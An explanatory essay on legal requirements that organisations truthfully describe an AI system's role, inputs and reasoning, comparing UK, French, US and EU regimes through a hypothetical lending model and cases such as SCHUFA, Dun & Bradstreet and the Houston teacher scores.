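# Requiring a truthful description of what an AI system does before it may be used

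## What the requirement says and where the idea comes from

Banks, hospitals and government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which scan a doctor looks at first and whose benefit claim gets a second check. Often nobody, including the people who built the system, can say exactly how it reached a particular result. A description requirement addresses this by allowing an organisation to use an AI system only if someone can truthfully state the system's role (what it contributes to a decision, and how much people or other systems contribute), its inputs (the information it actually used, and where that came from) and its reasoning (how it got from the inputs to the result). Several laws contain parts of this rule. The purest statement of the idea comes from a committee of the British Parliament.

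In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence held that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can produce "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". The committee recognised that some uses of deep neural networks, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, might have to wait because nobody could yet explain their decisions thoroughly. For safety-critical fields, it wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI, even if it was less powerful and less accurate.

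Others had made similar demands a few months earlier. In *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, the AI Now Institute recommended that agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education stop using systems whose workings outsiders cannot see. Nextgov put the demand more bluntly in its headline, *If the US Government Can't Explain AI's Decisions It Shouldn't Use It* (2017), than AI Now had. AI Now's stated minimum was that outsiders could audit, test and review the systems, which is much less than explaining each decision.

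The Lords committee's main reason was trust, because it did not think AI could become an integral part of society while people found it unintelligible. It also worried that the data protection bill then before Parliament protected people only against "significant" decisions that a machine made alone. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told the committee that machines make few highly significant decisions alone. Officials mostly use the software as an aid, for example in detecting child abuse, so a system could seriously affect someone's life and still fall outside the safeguards.

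Several witnesses disagreed with the whole approach. Nvidia, the chip maker, argued that machine learning code is often shorter and simpler than ordinary software, and that people already rely every day on systems too complex to grasp as a whole. It thought the sensible approach was to break such systems into parts and test the parts. The investment firm Deep Science Ventures was among those who thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers, who can also be illogical and impenetrable. A group of Edinburgh academics called the decisions of deep learning "completely unintelligible" but drew the opposite conclusion from the committee's. They would license critical systems that pass standardised tests, regardless of how those systems work internally, an alternative with its own literature and problems. Nvidia's point about short code is true but doesn't help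 much because, as the committee noted, someone can read a system's source code and still not learn why it made a particular decision.

The UK government, in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), declined to go as far. Ministers agreed that transparency mattered, but thought that too much emphasis on it could deter development and that it was sometimes "prohibitively difficult" to achieve with deep learning. The health department was the most concerned. It expected many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, to rely on deep learning, and thought so broad a rule could deny patients part of their care. It preferred techniques that "mitigate or bypass the black box problem", such as counterfactuals, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the result, and accounts of how heavily the algorithm weighed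 each input. A patient could learn something from either, but neither is a full explanation or shows whether the account matches what the model did.

When the Lords debated the report that November (Hansard, 2018), the committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, complained of "only qualified acceptance" by the health department. Lord Henley, answering for the government, recalled that a man with a red flag once had to walk in front of motor cars, until governments saw that this was holding back the industry. Henley was speaking about regulating AI in general. The comparison is weak as a reply to this proposal, since the flag slowed every car and the committee wanted to delay only consequential systems that could not produce an explanation. The committee had also set out no mechanism for carrying out its proposal. It thought AI-specific regulation inappropriate at that stage and expected existing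 regulators to step in if companies did not improve.

### Learned models and why their makers may not understand them

In a hypothetical case, a lender buys a model from a software firm to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. The firm, which builds the system, is usually called the developer, and the lender, which uses it for a task, is called the deployer. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above 10 per cent. The model estimates 12 per cent for one applicant, so the lender refuses her a loan.

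An ordinary program for this job would follow rules that a person wrote, such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments". A learned model's behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that are fitted to data. The firm collects records of past loans whose outcomes it knows and starts with arbitrary weights. The model makes an estimate for each past borrower, and a training procedure measures how far the estimates are from the actual outcomes. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the firm freezes the weights, none of which anyone there chose, and ships the model.

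This need not produce anything obscure. Suppose the firm had fitted just three weights and a constant:

$$z = -3.5 + 0.03\,d + 0.5\,m - 0.1\,y, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $d$ is the applicant's debt as a percentage of yearly income, $m$ the number of payments missed in the last two years, $y$ the number of years in the current job, and $p$ the estimated chance of default. With $d=40$, $m=1$ and $y=2$, $z$ is −2 and $p$ is about 12 per cent. Without the missed payment, $p$ falls to about 8 per cent and she gets the loan. A model this simple is interpretable by design, which means people can follow its whole calculation.

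But the firm in this example built a deep neural network with two hundred inputs. Such a network computes many weighted sums like $z$, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, uses the results as inputs to another set of sums, and repeats this for several layers. The 12 per cent estimate then depends on perhaps a million weights. A missed payment may raise one applicant's estimate sharply and hardly change another's, depending on everything else in the file.

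The firm can still print out every number. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, concede that such a printout is in a sense a complete account of what the network did, but point out that nobody can understand it for all but trivial problems. The Lords committee had heard evidence that even developers cannot always be sure which factors led a deep learning system to one answer over another. A later briefing for Parliament, *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), warned that a complete explanation may not be possible in some cases.

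Complexity of this kind is only one cause of opacity, which means that people cannot state how a system works. Another is secrecy. The firm may understand its model quite well and refuse to show it to the lender, or the lender may refuse to show it to the applicant. A third is lack of expertise. The lender's loan officers could not read the network even if they had all its files. The Royal Statistical Society, in *Regulating AI*, observes that understanding AI models is a specialised skill which the sectors using them don't naturally have. It adds that one organisation routinely develops a system and another deploys it, while the people relying on it see little of how it works.

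The causes need different remedies. A court or regulator can order a secretive firm to disclose, and a lender can hire or train people who understand models. Neither step helps when even the developer cannot explain a neural network. A description requirement is most restrictive in that case, because complying means finding an explanation, switching to a simpler model or not using a model at all.

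### The blanks in the rule

The requirement "You must be able to explain it" is too vague to obey or enforce. To be usable, it must specify who must describe the system, to whom, when, and in what detail, how accurate the description must be, and what happens if nobody can provide one.

The Lords committee's wording is odd about who must explain a decision, because it asks that the *system* generate the explanation. Most legal duties fall on people or organisations, and with good reason, since a program can produce a fluent explanation of its decision whether or not the explanation is right. In the running case, the duty could fall on the lender, which dealt with the applicant, or on the firm, which knows more about the model. A rule that names only the lender will need some way to get information from the firm.

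Much of what a description should contain depends on who it is for. The committee compared the owner of a self-driving car, who wants to know why it took a certain route, with an investigator, who needs far finer detail to find out why it crashed. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the committee that giving "everybody everything" can be actively unhelpful, because recipients have to be able to get at the information, understand it to some extent and criticise it.

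Chris Reed, a professor of law at Queen Mary University of London, distinguished explaining how a system decides before anyone uses it from finding out afterwards by testing how it performs in the same circumstances. He thought a lack of advance explanation was tolerable where the benefits to society are large and money can compensate for the losses, but not where fundamental rights are at risk. The committee's phrase "decisions it will take" refers to future decisions, which makes its requirement more demanding than a duty to give reasons after a refusal. The lender would have to know before the first person applies that it can account for any result the model returns.

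Sheh and Monteath draw useful distinctions about the detail and truth of explanations. An explanation can name only the inputs that affected the output ("your debts and your payment record"), or it can show how they affected it, as the three-weight formula does. It can also describe how training produced the model, which someone needs to know to work out where else the model will make the same mistake.

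An explanation can come from the process that produced the decision or from a separate method that approximates the model afterwards, in the extreme case using only its inputs and outputs. The second kind is commonly called a post-hoc explanation. Sheh and Monteath note that any number of explanations can fit a given decision, but only one matches what really happened. An explanation that does match is called faithful. The person who receives an explanation may have no way to tell whether it is faithful.

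Sheh and Monteath accept a plausible story when a service robot explains its route around a building, but they want the true process for accident investigation and legal compliance. The committee's word "satisfactory" doesn't settle which of these is required. "You missed a payment" might completely satisfy the refused applicant, but it would be false as a reason if the network would have refused her even without the missed payment.

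The last blank is the consequence, which can range from nothing, to a fine or the cancellation of a single decision, to a ban on the system. People confuse three different rules here, and the lender example shows how much they differ.

A duty to publish a description requires the lender to put something on record. Britain has a rule like this for central government. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), departments and their arm's-length bodies have had to publish details of their algorithmic tools since February 2024, including how the tools reach decisions and how people oversee them. By November 2025 there were a little over 36 such records. A department that cannot explain its model can publish a record with little detail and keep using the model.

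Ordinary consumer law includes duties not to publish false descriptions. A lender can meet such a duty by publishing no description, or by admitting that it doesn't know how its neural network works.

The description requirement itself bars anyone from using an AI system unless they can truthfully describe what it does. It is the only one of these rules under which a lender that honestly answers "we don't know" may not use the system. Under the others, ignorance does the lender little harm and may even be convenient.

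Clement-Jones later tried to put something close to this into law for the public sector. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2024) would require public authorities to publish a record of each system and arrange personalised explanations for the people affected. Clause 8 would forbid them to use a system at all where practical barriers limit their ability to assess or monitor it. The clause lists contracts, technical measures and intellectual property as examples of such barriers, so it covers secrecy. It is less clear whether it would cover a network that everyone may inspect but nobody understands. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*, the government had "reservations" and thought that the publication standard and its own data reforms dealt with the issue. UK Parliament's record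 of the bill shows that it had reached the Commons by September 2025 but had not become an Act.

### Role, inputs and reasoning

The division into role, inputs and reasoning follows French administrative law. Under the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017*, which added article R. 311-3-1-2 to the code on relations between the public and the administration, a person about whom a public body has made an individual decision on the basis of an algorithm can ask for:

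1. the degree to which the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way;
2. the data it processed and their sources;
3. its parameters and, where there are any, their weights, as applied to that person's situation;
4. the operations it carried out.

The first item is the role, the data and their sources are the inputs, and the last two items together are the reasoning. The administration must answer in an intelligible form, but it may withhold secrets that the law protects.

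Part of this requirement dates from France's first data protection law. Article 3 of its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results are used against them. This was reasonable in 1977 because a programmer had written the reasoning down. The 2017 decree added disclosure of the algorithm's role in the decision, and with it coverage of decisions in which the algorithm played only a part. Veale had recommended French law to the Lords committee because of this coverage.

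The decree falls short of a description requirement because the person has to ask, the answer comes after the decision, and a month's silence counts as a refusal. Etalab's *Webinaire algorithmes* (2020), guidance from the French government's data office, explains that since 1 July 2020 a fully automated decision is void if it lacks the notice telling people that an algorithm was involved. This harsher sanction applies to a missing notice, not a missing explanation. France's Constitutional Council went much further in 2018.

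The decree binds only public bodies, but its list is also useful for questioning a private lender. (American credit law already requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal.) To describe the system's role, the lender would have to state that the network supplies an estimate, that managers chose the 10 per cent cut-off, and that a loan officer signs the refusal. It would also have to state how much the officer's review affects the outcome. If officers overturn one refusal in a thousand, "a member of staff makes the final decision" is formally accurate but misleading. The Clement-Jones bill would provide evidence of this by requiring logs of whether the final decision followed the system's recommendation.

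The lender would have to list the inputs the network used in this applicant's case, which may differ from what the form asked her for. Some came from the form, some from a credit reference agency and some from her spending on a card she holds with the lender. If the agency has mixed up her file with a stranger's, the missed payment isn't hers, and she can only find that out if the lender tells her where the entry came from.

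The lender gets into trouble when it has to describe the reasoning. With the three-weight formula, it could copy out the sum, and the French list of parameters, weights and operations seems to have been written with such a formula in mind. The network also has parameters and weights, but about a million of them. Handing them all over would cover the list but fail the demand for an intelligible form. The applicant wants to know why her estimate was 12 per cent rather than 9, and quite possibly nobody at the lender or the firm could tell her.

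## Laws that forbid using a system whose decisions cannot be explained

An American lender would have to tell the refused applicant why it turned her down. Congress gave credit applicants this right in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Under that law and the five other regimes below, it has some legal consequence whether an organisation can explain its system or let the people affected check it. None of them contains the whole description requirement, and some only require an organisation to hand over information.

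### American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies when a lender refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a limit. The lender must then give the person specific reasons in writing, or explain how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, says the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for ...". A lender cannot meet this duty by citing its internal policy or a failed score, so "your estimated chance of default was above 10 per cent" would not be enough.

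The official interpretations of Regulation B are stricter about truth. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant will not understand why it matters.

But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Of a system's role, inputs and reasoning, American credit law covers little beyond the inputs that mattered most. Our lender would have to know which of the network's two hundred inputs were chiefly responsible for the refusal, which is hard because there are several competing ways to calculate this. It would not have to explain why the estimate was 12 per cent rather than 9.

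The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that administers the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that a lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model prevents the lender from giving the accurate reasons that ECOA requires. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was "not a cognizable defense". The CFPB derived this ban on unexplainable models from a duty to give reasons that Congress had written decades earlier.

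Many lenders would reply that they get their reasons from a post-hoc approximation of the model. The CFPB wrote in the circular's first endnote that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of such approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. A lender that uses an approximation because it can't see how the model works will struggle to check whether the two work the same way. It can check that both refuse the same people, but they could do so for different reasons.

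The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses lenders that explain a decision by choosing the closest reason on a standard form. If an algorithm marks someone down for their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" is too vague, and the lender would probably have to name the type of shop or goods.

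Neither circular is still in force. The Bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and that people's reliance on non-binding documents was not a good enough reason to keep them. The Bureau also said that much of its past guidance had gone beyond the statutes, but it did not single out the circulars on credit models or argue that ECOA permits models nobody can explain. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

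The withdrawal had limited legal effect because the circulars imposed no legal requirements on outsiders, as the CFPB had stated in the second one. The CFPB had inferred the ban from the statute, the regulation and its official interpretations, and a court can still do the same. Section 706 of ECOA lets refused applicants sue for damages and equitable relief, as the law firm Venable notes in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). State attorneys general can also enforce federal consumer finance law. The withdrawal did remove a federal regulator's public warning that it regarded these models as illegal.

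The Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. In *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the law firm Cooley lists three changes, none of which concerns notices of refusal. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the new rule, confirms that the section on those notices is unchanged.

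One of the changes does make the reasons less useful to the applicant. The new rule rejects Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking criterion that fell harder on a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. An applicant who learns that the network marked her down for the shops she uses could once have argued that this disproportionately hurt people of her ethnic origin. Under the amended regulation, she would have to show that the lender intended it. NCLC reports that a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington seeks to overturn the rule.

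A lender that cannot explain its network's decisions therefore breaks the law each time it refuses someone without giving accurate reasons. ECOA doesn't require lenders to explain approvals, but a credit model that can't lawfully refuse anyone is of little use.

### The French Constitutional Council's conditions

French law expressly bans the use of systems whose decisions cannot be explained, but only by public bodies. In 2018 Parliament expanded the circumstances in which an administration may make a decision about someone by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution. They argued, among other things, that "self-learning" algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so the administration would be unable to know which rules had produced a decision.

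The Council upheld the law, with conditions, in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018). Under paragraph 69, the algorithm may apply only rules and criteria that the controller (the body responsible for the processing) has defined in advance.

Under paragraph 70, if a public body cannot disclose an algorithm's principles of operation without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not base any individual decision on that algorithm alone. The body may still keep the secret, as it may under the 2017 decree. The paragraph also excludes sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, from decisions based solely on an algorithm. When someone appeals to the administration, officials must decide again without relying exclusively on the algorithm.

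Paragraph 71 comes closest to a description requirement. The controller must have enough command of the processing and its changes to explain to the person, "en détail et sous une forme intelligible" (in detail and in an intelligible form), how it was applied to them. The Council concluded that no public body may rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation.

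Most learned models don't revise their own rules while in use. Suppose a French benefits office trains a network like the lender's, tests it, freezes the weights and uses it to decide claims. Each year the office trains a new version and approves it before release. The rules change only when the office changes them, so the ban on self-revising algorithms does not apply to this network.

The duty to explain probably rules out a model with frozen weights. The Council derived the ban from that duty, and freezing a million weights does not make them intelligible. Paragraph 69 creates a similar difficulty, because it is odd to say that the office defined rules in advance if nobody there can state them. The office could truthfully answer that the weights existed before the claim arrived and that it formally adopted them, but then "defined" would mean something like "installed".

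Some doubt remains because the Council stated the consequence only for secret and self-revising algorithms. An office with a frozen network could argue that a list of the main factors is detailed enough. It could more easily avoid all these conditions by having an official make the final decision, since they apply to decisions based on the algorithm alone.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

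The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person facing such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or just a general account of the system.

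The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

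An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went back to court, where an expert listed what she should receive. The list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a year of scores produced by the same rule, so she could check the agency's account. The Vienna judges asked the EU court whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

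The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", which must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that Article 22 lets people contest an automated decision, and they can't do so effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because it isn't concise and intelligible and so doesn't help an ordinary person object. The court added that a company must explain its operations even if they are complex.

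It then suggested that, in a case like this one, a national court could accept a simpler explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Our lender could tell the applicant what her estimate would have been without the missed payment, which would give her something specific to dispute.

The suggestion also makes it much easier for companies with opaque models to comply. To produce such a counterfactual, the lender changes one entry and runs the network again to get a new estimate, which requires no understanding of the network's weights. A counterfactual can be true, but it describes only how the model behaves for inputs close to one applicant's, which is less than "the procedure and principles actually applied". The court left it to the Austrian judges to decide whether a counterfactual would be sufficient for CK.

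The ruling also affects who must explain a decision. In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the court had held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that this happens when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with someone. A credit agency therefore cannot leave all the explaining to the companies that use its scores. If it claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

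A company that fails to explain infringes the GDPR and risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The judgment does not expressly bar the system. One could argue from the court's premises that the system is barred, because fully automated decisions are lawful under the contract and consent exceptions only if people can contest them, and people can't properly contest a decision that nobody can explain. The court did not draw that conclusion. In practice the remedy is slow. CK won her case in 2019 and was still waiting for the explanation more than five years later.

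### The EU AI Act and its new dates

Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider, roughly the developer, to draw up technical documentation before putting a high-risk system on the market. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise for. Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the lender's network would be covered.

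This seems to be a description requirement, and the firm that built the network could satisfy the part about logic in a few sentences. It could write that the network takes two hundred inputs, passes them through several layers of weighted sums and estimates the chance of default, and that training adjusted the weights to reduce errors on past loans. This would be true, but it would not explain why the estimate for any particular applicant was above 10 per cent. A regulator can take a system off the market if the provider persistently fails to produce the documentation, but it would struggle to do so merely because the documentation describes a network that nobody understands.

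Article 13 may be more demanding, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A strict regulator could read this as limiting how opaque a system may be, while a lenient one could accept good instructions and accuracy figures. The article doesn't clearly rule out either reading.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, points out that the duty falls on the deployer and applies even when a person made the decision based on the system's output. Article 86 is wider than the GDPR in this respect but narrower in what must be explained, because "the main elements of the decision" need not include the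 model's reasoning. The lender might give only the estimate, the cut-off and the fact that an officer confirmed the refusal. It is unclear whether a court would consider this explanation meaningful.

Few people can use any of these provisions yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 11 and 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Once they apply, smaller companies will be able to give the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

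The amendments did not change Article 86 or postpone it. *Article 113*, the compliance company Holistic AI's reproduction of the current timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. The right to an explanation is therefore formally in force already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, which starts in December 2027.

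The transitional rule for existing systems is a bigger obstacle. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers so, read literally, the rule means a lender already using its network owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 unless the design changes significantly.

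Under the exemption in the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. But providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court might read the exemption more narrowly for Article 86, since a right to an explanation does not require anyone to redesign a product. For now, people refused a loan by a private lender have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

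### Teachers' secret scores in Houston

The US Constitution can also restrict the government's use of a system that people cannot check. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". A job can count as property for a state school teacher whose contract protects them from arbitrary dismissal.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged EVAAS, a scoring system that estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress in tests. The district used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS, the private company that calculated them, treated its software and methods as trade secrets. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information available to them. The teachers' expert could not either, despite having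 much more access to the code than a teacher would get.

Judge Stephen Smith, of the federal court in Houston, was particularly concerned about mistakes. A typing error or a bug could produce a wrong score, and the teacher would have no way to find the error. Even a known mistake would be hard to correct, because each score depended on everyone else's. The district had told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which would be expensive and could change other teachers' scores.

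The judge held that the due process claim could go to trial, but he rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for policy. He did not think SAS had to give up its secrets. If a public body bases such serious decisions on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. The French Council reached much the same position a year later.

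The district settled before trial in October 2017, agreeing not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The ruling is therefore an early decision by a single trial court, and other courts do not have to follow it.

The teachers' case also involves a different kind of opacity from the lender's. The teachers needed to check the calculation. If SAS had published its code and data, an expert could have rerun the program and confirmed each score, which would have met the judge's main objection. Anyone with a neural network's files could check its outputs in the same way, even without understanding how it produced them. On this reasoning, the Constitution protects people against secret systems but does not clearly protect them against published systems that nobody can explain.

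### Software that a doctor can check

Explainability can help medical software avoid regulation in the United States. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some programs that advise health professionals from regulation as medical devices by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and is not meant to rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical images or advise patients.

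A program that suggests a blood pressure drug, cites the published guideline and shows which of the patient's results it used would easily satisfy such a law, because the doctor can read the guideline and disagree. A neural network that recommends a drug after processing thousands of past patients' records is a much harder case, because the doctor may have nothing to review except the network itself.

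In its guidance on the exemption, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they developed it on and how well it performed in validation. It also wants the doctor to see the patient information behind a recommendation and to know if anything important was missing. Urgent decisions are a problem because a doctor with no time to review the basis for a recommendation will tend to follow the software. The agency relaxed the guidance in January 2026, saying among other things that it would not enforce device rules against a program that offers a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The FDA could not remove the condition about independent review because it is in the statute.

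The FDA's guidance doesn't fully match what Congress wrote. A summary of a network's method, training data and test results may help a doctor decide how far to trust it in general, but it doesn't explain why the network recommended this drug for this patient, which is the more natural meaning of "the basis" for a recommendation. A maker could follow the guidance and still leave the doctor with little to review except the network's track record.

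A maker that cannot meet the condition may still sell the software, but the FDA will treat it as a device. Depending on the risk, the maker may then need the agency's authorisation, which requires more testing to show that the product is safe and effective. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, many of which use deep learning to read scans, without requiring their makers to explain each result.

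### From disclosure to a true bar

The table ranks the six regimes by what happens to an organisation that admits it cannot explain its system, from the weakest consequence to the strongest.

| Regime | Consequence of "we don't know how it reached this result" |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer documents the general logic and may sell the system |
| FDA exemption | The maker loses the exemption and must follow the rules for devices |
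| GDPR | The company infringes the right to an explanation and risks a fine, unless a counterfactual is enough |
| Houston ruling | A public employer may have to stop using scores that staff cannot check |
| US credit law | The lender breaks the law whenever it refuses someone without accurate reasons |
| French Constitutional Council | A public body may not let the system decide alone |

The AI Act ranks last of the six, although it is the only one that requires a written description of every covered system before sale. The required description is so general that almost any developer could write one. If regulators read Article 13 strictly, the Act could rank several places higher. The FDA rule affects opaque software more because it can lead to a long and expensive review, but a maker can pass that review without explaining anything.

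The order of the top two is debatable. French law ranks first because the Council explicitly said that public bodies may not rely solely on certain systems, and its rulings bind them. The American ban depends on an inference that the responsible regulator no longer promotes. But American credit law is harder to avoid, because it covers private as well as public lenders, and a lender that adds a human reviewer must still give accurate reasons for refusing credit. A French public body can avoid the ban by having an official make the decision, and the Council did not specify how much the official must do.

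## Describing a system's role and its inputs

An organisation can describe most of a system's role and inputs from records of what people did and what data went in, without understanding the model's weights. For example, a French official who signs off an algorithm's result may review the whole file or merely press a key, and that depends on how the office works, not on the model. Public bodies still misdescribe both the role and the inputs, sometimes for systems that do little more than add up points.

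### When a person only confirms

A system has the sole role in a decision if its result takes effect without anyone considering anything else, as when a tax office calculates a bill. Its role is decisive if a person formally makes the decision but nearly always follows the result. It is advisory if the person weighs the result against other information and sometimes decides differently. Organisations have an incentive to call their systems advisory, because Article 22 of the GDPR and the French Council's conditions cover only decisions based solely on automated processing.

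The EU's top court, the CJEU, made this harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Formally, SCHUFA had only supplied the score, and the bank had made the decision.

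In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". It therefore treated a score on which a lender draws strongly as an automated decision in itself. If it hadn't, nobody would have owed OQ a useful explanation. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the logic, and the bank didn't know it.

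A system's role depends on how people use it. The same credit score could be decisive at a bank that rejects everyone with a low score and advisory at one that lends to half of them. A credit agency therefore can't truthfully describe the role of its scores unless the banks tell it how they use them.

The ruling also raises a question about decisions made in several stages. France's Defender of Rights, an independent institution that handles complaints about public services, discusses such decisions in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024). French family benefit offices use risk scores to help choose which claimants to inspect. A score doesn't cut anyone's benefit, but it may be the main reason an inspector opened the file. If the office describes only the final decision, it can leave out the stage where the algorithm mattered most.

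According to the Defender's report, always pressing "confirm" without checking anything is not human intervention, so the decision is fully automated whatever the office calls it. One of its cases is Affelnet, the software that helps allocate French teenagers to their next school. Affelnet gives each pupil points for factors such as school results and the family's order of preference. The regional director of education is supposed to assign the places, with a committee's help.

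In 2021 a girl got none of her choices in Affelnet's first round. Her parents were astonished, given her grades, and asked to see the figures, which showed a score of 0.000 for her school results. The authority corrected the error and later suggested that such a score could mean a pupil had been absent or exempt. But nobody had checked, and the authority gave the Defender no evidence that the committee had taken part.

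Anyone could have followed the arithmetic in this case, but the official account of who made the decision was wrong, and so was one of the inputs. The Defender suspects that Affelnet decides some pupils' cases automatically "on a massive scale". A single complaint can't establish the scale, but a committee that read the files would probably have noticed a girl with good grades and a score of zero.

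Workload is weaker evidence. On Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, the law degree at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne received 14,777 applications in 2018. The admissions board had about a month to rank them, and French law bars it from relying exclusively on an algorithm. At five minutes per application, nine people working full time could barely have finished in that time. The board's members presumably had other work, so it is reasonable to doubt that they read every application, but the figures alone don't prove that they skipped any.

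Approval rates have a similar weakness. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, regards the rate at which people approve a machine's results as one of the main signs that they defer to it too much. But officials could also approve nearly everything because the system is nearly always right.

The lender from the earlier example could test whether its loan officers defer to the network or just agree with it. Suppose the network recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, and the officers, who see its estimates, approve one of them anyway. The lender then gives the same files to other officers without the estimates. If they approve 150, the network is changing many outcomes and the lender can't truthfully call it advisory. If they approve two, the officers mostly agree with the network and the low rate of overruling is harmless. This experiment measures the system's role without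 anyone having to look inside the network, though it can't show whose decisions are better.

Liane Huttner, a legal scholar whose proposal the Defender takes up, would look at the result instead of the official. She calls a result "directly applicable" if it is clear, precise and complete enough to be the decision, and the Defender would then apply the rules for fully automated decisions. "Refuse: 12 per cent, above the cut-off" would qualify. An estimate of 12 per cent with no cut-off probably wouldn't, because the officer still has to decide what to do with it.

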